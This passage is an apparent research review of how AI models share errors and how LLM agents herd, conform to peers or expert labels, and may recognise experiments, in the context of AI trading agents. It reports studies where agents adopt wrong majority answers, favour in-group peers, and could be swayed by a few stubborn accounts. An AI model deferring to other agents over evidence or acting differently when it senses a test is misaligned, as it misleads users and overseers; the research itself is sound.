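In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Asked which of two responses was better, each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5, because their errors correlated at 0.21. But those judges were right only 63% of the time on average, so few people would choose them just because they were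 more independent.

Some of the similarity between copies of a model may come from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers people or other raters prefer. Begin and colleagues found that in one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger one. When Hossain and colleagues applied a related training method to three different models, the correlation among the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results could hold if this kind of training makes copies of the same model agree more without making different models more alike.

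Models can also disagree substantially about financial text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same company calls on thirteen measures. The average correlation between two models' scores was about 0.52, and the spread between models on a single call was about three-quarters as large as the overall variation in scores. The models' errors may be less correlated than their scores, because some of the agreement must come from reading the calls correctly.

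### Hard questions that everyone misses

Errors can correlate because some questions are harder than others, even when the agents share no flaw. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that every agent gets them right. On the other half, each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Errors across the whole test then correlate at 0.25, so by the formula a group of any size counts as at most four independent agents. Yet the majority of 1,000 agents would almost always be right, even on the hard questions.

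*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, accounting for some questions being harder than others. The excess correlation shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

This doesn't prove the models are independent, because the analysis estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have learned the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

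Two studies avoid this problem by measuring difficulty without using the models under test. Guneet Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who labelled each item. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues used small models' errors to estimate how hard each question was for the leading models. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Neither method can rule out that some questions are hard only for advanced AI.

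A more convincing test is whether groups outperform individuals. In the example above, a large group's accuracy would rise from 80% to nearly 100%, but the nine-model panel and the teams of thirty copies hardly improved. Whatever the cause, voting or averaging couldn't remove the errors that remained.

People share errors too. Guneet Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people because their majority view is the answer key. It also assumes that people's answers to a given question are independent.

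### Whether better models err more alike

Several studies find that more accurate models have more similar errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues estimate that when both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they match on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often. On the Hugging Face data, the increase is about 5 points. The high correlation between the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested fits this pattern.

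Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose two models each misjudge 4% of two-choice questions and the key is wrong on 4%, all independently. Where the key is wrong, both models usually answer correctly and are marked wrong. Each model then appears to be about 92% accurate, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.46, although their actual errors are independent. Faulty keys matter most for very accurate models, because they account for a larger share of those models' apparent errors.

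Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they report this for the small models, where the effect should be weakest. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for errors in their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. But their models were also much less accurate than the leading ones.

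An experiment by Ross and colleagues avoids the problem because it has no answer key. Seven models each made trading decisions in 64 scenarios that differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five responses to each scenario and subtracted the part that the price gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders matched across the 21 pairs of models.

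The correlation was higher for pairs of models that scored better on general ability tests. Average ability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the ability test used. The relationship is strong, but the sample is small. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could have a large effect.

The correlations may also partly reflect sensible responses to volatility or analysts' views rather than shared mistakes, because only the response to the price gap has been subtracted. A more capable model may respond to these cues more consistently, which would raise its correlation with other models even if they shared no error. The risk floor depends on σ² as well as ρ, so it could fall if better models became less erratic. Ross and colleagues report a single floor of 0.010 for the whole panel, compared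 with a variance of 0.021 for one model, so adding more models of this kind could remove at most about half the variance.

### An estimate for AI investors

Saurabh Kohli uses this result in the estimate that AI wealth-management agents are worth about 2.0 independent investors. The formula behind that figure is:

1 / ((1−h) × (c + (1−c)H))

H is the concentration index for model providers, c is the share of variation in the models' views that is common to all providers, and h is the share of variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances.

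Kohli sets c at 0.48 and h at 0.4. The estimate is then 2.7, compared with 2.0 for consumer chatbots, because concentration is lower among business customers.

Only H comes from market data, and those data have the problems described earlier. The value of c comes from the floor that Ross and colleagues calculated, so it rests on one experiment with seven models. Kohli gives no source for h, the value that matters most. Elsewhere in the paper Kohli varies h from 0.2 to 0.9, and over that range the consumer estimate goes from 1.5 to about 12.

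The more the advice varies with clients' circumstances, the more independent the agents remain. If it varies little, they behave almost like a single investor. Nobody seems to have measured this variation for real customers, but a broker could by comparing how its customers' agents respond to the same news.

### Whether a shared provider matters

Saurabh Kohli's formula treats all of a provider's customers as users of the same model. With the values above, the views of two agents correlate at 0.60 if they share a provider and at 0.29 if they don't. Measurements support a gap of roughly that size between agents that share a *model*. The evidence for different models from the same company is much weaker:

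| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Same model or different models | Correlation of 0.68 or 0.40 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Same model or different models | Correlation of 0.91 or 0.59 |
| Kim and colleagues | Different models, same company or not | Wrong answers match 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, 2.2 on Helm |
| Guneet Kohli | Different models, same family or not | Correlation of 0.44 or 0.39 |
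| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models, same provider or not | Correlation of 0.40 or 0.42 |
| Ross and colleagues | Different models, same provider or not | No significant difference |

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict over whether sharing a provider matters. Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs of models from Hugging Face, enough to detect a small effect. The paper by Ross and colleagues lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to show that a shared provider has no effect. Guneet Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies.

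On Hugging Face, where developers publish their models' architectures, models with the same base architecture also matched on wrong answers 7.6 points more often, in addition to any effect of coming from the same company.

The evidence suggests that models from the same company are slightly more alike than models from different companies, and that agents running the exact same model are much more alike. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence of independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger of two Alibaba Qwen models made errors more similar to those of Google's Gemma than to those of the smaller Qwen model.

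An index of concentration should therefore count models rather than companies. Market shares overstate the monoculture when a provider's customers use several quite different models, and understate it when two providers resell the same model.

### Forecasts and leaked answers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability for events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. At that average, the formula implies that the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's estimate is about 1.3).

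Some outcomes may have appeared in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and the average correlation without those questions was 0.78. This check misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen, but such leaks would make the models look less alike. Leaks therefore don't seem to explain the high correlation.

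Spiro's measure of error is a bigger problem. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasts of the same event therefore have the same outcome subtracted from them, so even unrelated forecasts produce correlated errors. If two forecasters each pick random numbers between 0 and 100%, and half the events happen, their errors would correlate at 0.75, about the same as the models' errors.

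The correlations alone are therefore poor evidence that the models think alike. Spiro contrasts them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those come from earlier work on different questions. The direction of the models' errors is better evidence. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

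Spiro also asked whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards both the models' forecasts and the truth. Once Spiro accounted for the movement towards the truth, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to defer.

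The models may instead have learned their biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the community tended to be overoptimistic in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, although the comparison covers only five areas.

### Choices with no right answer

Agents can also make the same choice when none of them is wrong. For example, many investments could be reasonable, but one could become risky if too many agents choose it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of agreement with 16 models and 301 people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked them to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number, and measured how often two answers matched.

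When participants had no reason to match or differ, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 37%, and two people 14%. When participants earned a reward only if their answer differed from someone else's, matches fell to 27% for copies, 9% for different models and 4% for people.

The models' written reasoning usually reflected what the task required and discussed choosing obscure answers, but copies of the same model often gave the same obscure answer. Results varied widely between models. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, and copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Telling models that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

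Naming a city is very different from choosing a portfolio, and real trading agents have different instructions, clients and holdings. Still, the results suggest that agents looking for an overlooked stock could all find the same one. An instruction to avoid crowded trades may not work if every copy interprets it the same way.

### Whether agents read the same sources

Models that reason differently could still fail together if they all read the same page. Researchers have measured this overlap in sources mainly for AI search tools, which find web pages and cite them in their answers. Different tools cite surprisingly different pages.

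*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared four tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's, on the same questions in June 2026. A typical pair of tools shared 0.8% of the pages that either cited, and 2.7% of the websites. On the ten questions for which the study had answers from all four tools, no two tools shared a page among their first five citations.

Agents that use the same tool have much more in common. *Ask Again* (2026) asked each tool the same questions repeatedly. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about 54% of their websites, compared with 38% for Gemini and 85% for Perplexity. The studies used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

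Each tool also relies heavily on a small number of websites. Researchers measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found values between 0.63 and 0.83 for four tools and four consumer markets in early 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found values between 0.49 and 0.65 for ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini.

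Each tool can cite a few sites heavily and still overlap little with other tools, because those sites can differ between tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that many platforms cited some of the same popular sites, but most also cited many sites that the others rarely or never used. Chinese platforms seldom cited the English-language sites in the study, apart from technical ones.

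Dozens of websites can carry the same news-agency report or company press release, but these studies count them as separate sources. Answers can also be similar even when they cite different websites. In *Ask Again*, the similarity between two ChatGPT answers that used the same search query was 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they cited the same websites and 0.77 when they cited different ones.

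None of these studies covered trading agents, which may get most of their information from market data feeds. On Robinhood, agents have the same feeds by default, so they may share far more sources than general search tools do.

Overlap may also be greater where less information is available. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search tools shared more sources on niche subjects, where they drew on a few review sites and discussion threads. If this also holds for small companies, agents researching a thinly traded stock would tend to read the same few pages, and their combined orders would also move its price more than they would move a large company's.

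## Experiments: do AI agents herd when they see others' choices

Even agents that use different models and read different sources can lose their independence by watching one another. Researchers test for this by showing some agents what others chose, hiding it from the rest, and comparing the results. AI agents herd strongly in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

### How people behave in similar tests

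According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Anderson and Holt (1997) produced the first laboratory evidence of information cascades. They secretly picked one of two urns containing different mixes of balls. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and then announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right urn. Many participants went against their own draw once earlier announcements outweighed it, as cascade theory predicts, and some groups settled on the wrong urn. In later experiments, people often gave their own signals more weight than the theory predicts, which delays cascades.

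The Music Lab study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) gave people a more natural choice. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers split the visitors into nine separate "worlds". Visitors in one world saw only the songs, while those in the other eight also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular, and a song could succeed in one world and do poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads.

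These cascades tended to correct themselves. Van de Rijt (2022) reanalysed the data and found that, as more people chose, the songs' popularity moved closer to their appeal in the world without counts. Early luck gave some songs a lead, but enough later visitors seem to have chosen based on what they heard to shrink it.

### AI agents recommending songs

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted this design for AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with an invented background and favourite genres. A music generator produced 48 new songs, so the songs couldn't have been in the models' training data. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song.

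Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of these 16 worlds, the song titles appeared in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended songs came first (strong influence). All counts started at zero and changed after every agent.

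Hashemi and colleagues measured divergence and unpredictability. Divergence is the distance between the songs' shares of recommendations in a world with counts and their shares in the independent world. It shows that the counts changed what agents recommended. Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds with the same model and rules. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the gap is 8 percentage points. Unpredictability shows how far chance decided which songs benefited.

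Divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because divergence grows faster than the gaps it measures. When gaps are small, tripling all of them raises divergence roughly ninefold. The difference in unpredictability was smaller. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were slightly less predictable than people on average. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

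More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, a model's divergence had a correlation of −0.85 with its score on a general ability index. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but not under weak influence.

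Early choices had a lasting effect. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of later agents better than the independent world did for all 13 models under strong influence, and for 12 of them under weak influence. Among people, this was true only under strong influence.

The AI cascades were also less likely to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history into two halves and checked whether the second half matched the independent ranking better than the first. It did in 15 of 16 worlds in the human data. In the AI data, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Longer runs might have produced more correction.

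The comparison with humans is loose because people heard the songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick four. People were also much more drawn to songs near the top of the list than the agents were, so some of their apparent herding under strong influence may have been a response to position. If so, the true gap between people and AI is wider than measured.

Each world contained only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed group would herd less. The task also has no correct answer, since the independent ranking reflects the model's own taste. Recommending a popular song isn't an error in the way that buying a worthless share is.

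The task also gives agents a good reason to look at the counts, because they can learn little about a song from its title and can read only four sets of lyrics. When agents could read 12, both divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. Some of the fall may be mechanical, since each agent then considers three times as many songs.

### Agents trading at a price

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found almost no herding. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London in 2009, replacing the professionals with three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

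Eight agents traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. A private signal pointed to the right value 70% of the time. In each period, every agent stated what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and a computer then picked one agent to trade. An agent was in a cascade if it would buy after both signals or sell after both.

Cascades accounted for 0–5% of the AI agents' decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the AI agents traded against their signals, they always went against the crowd.

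In the main version, the price adjusts fully after each trade, so following one's own signal is always best. The AI agents fully followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. This fits Avery and Zemsky's argument that traders have no reason to herd when the price already reflects the information in earlier trades.

But the price can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the price never changed, and each agent's best choice was to copy the majority once purchases and sales differed by two. The AI agents still followed their own signals every time. They also never herded in a version where the price adjusted so slowly that herding could be profitable. Hansen and Lee classify decisions that follow the signal as "rational", but in these versions the agents were ignoring useful evidence.

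The agents' written reasons show the mistake of relying only on one's own signal. One Claude agent with a bad signal wanted to buy at a price of 15.52, because a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. An agent that also counted the two earlier purchases and four earlier sales would have valued the asset at about 7.

Agents like these don't start cascades because they hardly learn from one another. But they would also tend to buy during a justified fall, which would slow the price's move towards the asset's true value. Their resistance to herding may not carry over to models that are better at interpreting trades.

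The agents didn't follow the stated odds reliably either. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, reversing the usual association, the agents made very few rational choices.

Two other differences from the song experiment make a direct comparison difficult. Trading lasted eight periods, so a cascade had little time to grow. The models were also older than most of those that herded over songs, so better models alone are unlikely to explain the contrast.

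### When agents know how accurate their peers are

Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent got one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. Every clue and adviser was right 66.7% of the time in a medical task, 70% in an investment task and 55% in a legal task.

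Unlike the traders, these agents combined their own evidence with other people's. When the combined evidence favoured one option by at least two signals, they chose it in 98.6–100% of cases. An obvious reason for the difference is that Zhong and colleagues told the agents how accurate each adviser was, whereas the trading agents had to work out for themselves what to infer from a purchase.

Zhong and colleagues also estimated how much weight the agents gave each kind of evidence, where a weight of 1 means taking it at its stated strength. In the medical and investment tasks, the agents gave all evidence too little weight. In the legal task, they gave advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue only 0.81.

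With these weights, one adviser outweighs the agent's own clue, although the two are equally reliable. If agents chose in turn and behaved this way, everyone would copy the first choice, and the group would be right 55% of the time. If they followed their own clue when the evidence was tied, the cascade would be right about 60% of the time. The loss is only about five percentage points because each clue is weak.

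Low accuracy may not have caused the overweighting. The legal task also had a different story and wording, and agents may defer more readily to legal experts than to investment analysts. Testing all three accuracy levels within each story would separate the two explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show whether agents count copied choices as new evidence. The advisers' stated accuracy applied to opinions formed without outside information, so each opinion was separate evidence. In the song experiment, later recommendations partly copied earlier ones, and agents that count copies as new evidence would be expected to produce the lasting cascades seen there. But those agents differed in taste and had no right answer to find, so double counting is only one possible explanation.

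Agents seem to herd less when they have clear evidence of performance. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), simulated investors saw how many others used each trading style and how well the styles had performed. Half of the agents were given instructions that made them tend to herd. These instructions led agents built on Alibaba's Qwen to switch to the majority's style on weaker evidence of performance, but made little difference to agents built on the other three models, which mostly followed the performance figures.

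### What changes in larger groups

A group of AI agents can settle on an option that few of its members would choose alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current opinion, and asked it to choose one of the two. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and received no arguments or evidence.

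The chance that an agent chose opinion A fitted a simple formula:

½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The parameter β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time. But if almost everyone starts with B, a large group settles at about 94% for B and can stay there for a very long time. Each agent sees a large majority for B and usually joins it, which preserves the majority for the next agent. When β is 2, a group can get stuck on B only if h, its leaning towards A, is below about 0.27.

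More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When a model had a strong leaning, as Gemma did towards renewable energy over fossil fuels, groups returned to that leaning even from a very unfavourable start.

A temporary minority can also change a group's opinion permanently. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they were removed. On a trading platform, someone could try this by having a few accounts post the same view for a week. Real agents would usually have other evidence, though, which should make them harder to persuade.

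Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents. The agents met in pairs and each chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The models were GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues measured each model's response to every possible memory and then simulated agents that followed those responses.

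Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o initially had no preference between the words in one pair, but 60% of groups of three settled on the same one of the two, as did 72% of groups of 10, 98% of groups of 100 and all groups of 1,000. Interaction created a bias that no agent had at the start, and in other cases it reversed the agents' initial preference. For one pair of words with Llama, the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

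Differences in what the agents could see may explain why this seems to conflict with the song experiment, where worlds of 720 agents reached very different results. In the song worlds, everyone saw a total that included the earliest choices, so early luck affected everyone who came later. In the word game, agents met one partner at a time and forgot older encounters, so in a large group chance differences averaged out while the model's tendencies remained. Agents in the word game also earned points for matching, so the game is weaker evidence about agents whose only goal is a correct answer.

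Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, use a simplified model to show that when each agent takes in only a small part of what it sees, the group herds, and its effective sample size stays bounded however many agents join. When agents take in more, adding agents brings more information only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections.

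### Reputation and expert labels

An agent that copies a trader with a good record is responding to who made the choice as well as to the choice itself. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) isolates the effect of the source's identity. A model reads a passage, answers a yes-or-no question about medicine, science or law, and then learns that another assistant disagrees. The other assistant is anonymous in one condition and specialises in the field in another.

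In the best-controlled version of the experiment, both sources give the same two-sentence argument, so the prompts differ only in how they describe the source. With the expert label, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. The increase averaged only 2.0 points across four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra).

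A separate test varied the expert's stated reliability without changing the evidence. All five models tested reversed their answers more often when told the expert had a good track record, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. Grok 4.5 reversed its answer 8% of the time for an expert and 12% of the time for an expert with a good track record. When the prompt added that the expert might be wrong, the rate fell to 4%.

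Disagreement usually made the models less accurate because most of their initial answers were correct. If a model is right with probability a, revising improves its accuracy only if the rate at which it corrects wrong answers is more than a/(1−a) times the rate at which it abandons right ones. At 90% accuracy, that ratio is nine. In one test, GPT-4o mini initially got 91.8% of answers right. It then corrected 70% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points.

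The size of that loss depends on the experiment's design. The other source always contradicted the model, so when the model was right 90% of the time, the supposed expert was wrong 90% of the time. A real expert would be right more often, so deferring to one could be sensible. The experiment shows that a label can change decisions when the evidence stays the same, but not how much harm reputations cause in practice. The models also read about a track record instead of seeing one build up over time, as they would on a trading platform.

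In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. Labelling the peers as safety-aligned changed how often the models conformed, even though the label had no bearing on the question.

The models also conformed more to their own group. Conformity was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to a different one, even when the groups were just "blue" and "green". The effect is smaller than in people. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group, 8% with another group and 32% without groups.

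A single dissenter reduced conformity much more in people than in the models. In Asch's experiments, one peer who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, a correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer belonged to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Adding an independent peer may therefore do little if agents treat it as an outsider.

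Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that larger groups had more influence, but that a group's credibility label mattered more than its size. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), however, found no consistent effect of authority in eight models. Conformity to a stated norm was 80–88% whether the norm came from a casual remark by a few people or an order from senior management. Rates this high left little room for a stronger source to raise them. Following a workplace norm also differs from changing a factual judgement, since an agent can comply without believing the norm is right.

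### Whether the models recognise the test

Classic conformity experiments appear in many textbooks, so models may have learned the expected results in training. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines this problem in 576 simulations from 350 papers. It proposes six principles for credible simulations of human societies, including that agents shouldn't be able to identify what the experiment is testing.

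Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly inferred the purpose of the simulations from their instructions 65% of the time. They recognised studies of conformity and peer influence especially easily. Averaged across the six models, the purpose stayed hidden in only about 16% of cases.

The researchers then reran a herding experiment in a more natural form. In the original, a single agent saw how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, agents discussed the question around a table, and the tested agent had to work out the others' views from what they said. Agents herded less in the discussion, and the odds that an agent changed its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original. For example, if 40% of agents changed their answers in the discussion, about 51% would have done so when they saw the counts.

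This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the herding. A discussion also gives agents reasons, makes the majority harder to count, and lets them respond to one another. Any of these could have reduced conformity. The models that guessed an experiment's purpose had been asked about it directly, and they may not consider it when they are only taking part.

Models that can predict how people behave in an experiment don't necessarily behave that way themselves. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.85 at predicting the direction of each effect, but only 0.45 when simulated participants had to produce the effect through their actions. If models were acting out memorized results, the two scores should have been closer.

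The critique is strongest against claims that AI agents herd *like people*, or more than people. The six rules don't apply to studies of how AI systems behave. Real trading agents also see counts, such as the number of accounts that bought a share, so a test that displays counts can be realistic for them. But a model that recognises an experiment may behave differently in a real market. The review covers papers up to May 2026, so it doesn't include the new song experiment, although models could well recognise the Music Lab design.

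### Which tasks produce herding

The experiments differ in many ways at once, including the age of the models:

| Study | What agents saw of others | Their own evidence | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Running count of recommendations | 48 titles and the lyrics of four songs | 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Strong herding, little correction |
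| De Marzo and colleagues | Every other agent's opinion | Only the model's own leaning | Nine, including GPT-5 mini | Groups often stay with an option they would otherwise reject |
| Flint and colleagues | Partners' choices in the last five encounters | None, and matching earns points | GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B | Large groups almost always settle on the same word |
| Zhong and colleagues | One to three advisers of stated accuracy | One clue of stated accuracy | Nine, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Too much weight on advisers in the task with 55% accuracy |
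| Soffer and colleagues | Seven peers who are all wrong | A question with a right answer | 12 open-weight models | Models adopt the wrong answer 13% of the time |
| Tang and Lin | One source that disagrees | A passage that settles the question | Several generations, up to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 | Expert label adds about 2 points to reversals in newer models |
| Hansen and Lee | Past trades and a price | A signal that is right 70% of the time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro | Almost no cascades |

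Having only weak evidence of its own seems to be the best predictor that an agent will herd. The agents that herded most were choosing among song titles or unsupported opinions. Comparisons within single experiments also support this. Agents herded less when they could read more lyrics, and groups with a strong leaning resisted the majority.

Herding also depends on how others' choices are displayed. A running total keeps early choices in view, and ranking options by popularity strengthens the effect. In the song experiment, listing the most recommended titles first increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

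Written reasoning reduces herding. When Soffer and colleagues asked their models to reason before answering, conformity to the wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. This may also explain why studies disagree about whether stronger models herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found that they do, but their higher-scoring models were mostly reasoning models. De Marzo and colleagues, who turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum where they could, report that more advanced models follow the majority more. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found no relationship between ability and herding. Ability alone therefore doesn't reliably predict herding, and testing the same model with and without reasoning would be more informative.

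Giving agents a task with a right answer and stated probabilities probably helps, but it doesn't ensure that they use other agents' evidence well. A moving price also doesn't fully explain why there was little herding in Hansen and Lee's market, since the agents ignored the crowd even when the price was fixed.

A single trading agent can face both kinds of task. When it picks a few companies to research from a list of the most-bought shares, it has little evidence of its own and sees a running total, much like the agents choosing songs. When it then uses a company's accounts to value it and compares the result with the share price, it is closer to the agents in Hansen and Lee's market. It might judge each share carefully and still research the same few shares as everyone else.

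Developers could test an agent for herding before releasing it. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measuring how one agent responded to different numbers of sharers was enough to predict how far a post would spread through a whole network. Predictions that ignored the number of sharers failed, so a test that doesn't show the agent others' choices would miss herding.

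## Observation: what social-trading platforms show about following reputable traders

In the experiments so far, agents learned of an expert's reputation from a label in a prompt. On social-trading platforms, traders build their reputations in public over months, and other users risk real money by copying them. The platforms also record which trades are copies, unlike ordinary exchanges.

### How the platforms work

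The best-studied platform is eToro, a retail broker that dealt mainly in currencies in its early years. Each user's public profile shows their current trades, past performance and number of followers. *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012) describes three ways to trade there. A single trade is the user's own decision. In a copy trade, the user picks one of someone else's trades to repeat. In mirror trading, the user picks a person, and eToro automatically repeats every trade that person makes.

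eToro mirrors trades proportionally, so if a leader (the person being followed) stakes 1% of her money on a trade, eToro stakes 1% of the money that each follower has set aside for her. *Social media interactions and biases in investment decisions* (Pelster and Romero Gonzalez, 2016) reports that users could put up to 40% of their funds behind any one leader. Leaders also have a reason to seek followers. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports that eToro paid popular investors up to 2% a year of the money that followers had set aside to copy them.

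Most of that money follows very few people. Apesteguia and colleagues found about 194,000 ranked traders on eToro in May 2018, of whom only 1.25% had any copiers. The top 5% of those leaders, about 120 people, had 93% of all the copying links. Even if those 120 had equal followings and traded independently, the copiers would be equivalent to at most about 140 independent decision-makers, however many copiers there were.

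### What copying earned in the first eToro study

Pan and colleagues analysed 5.8 million trades made between August 2010 and January 2012. About 3 million were single trades, 2.7 million were mirror trades, and roughly 2% were copy trades. The average trade lost 2.8% of the amount staked, and only 16% of users made a profit. In euro–dollar trading, which made up 82% of transactions, mirror trades made a small profit on average, while single trades lost money.

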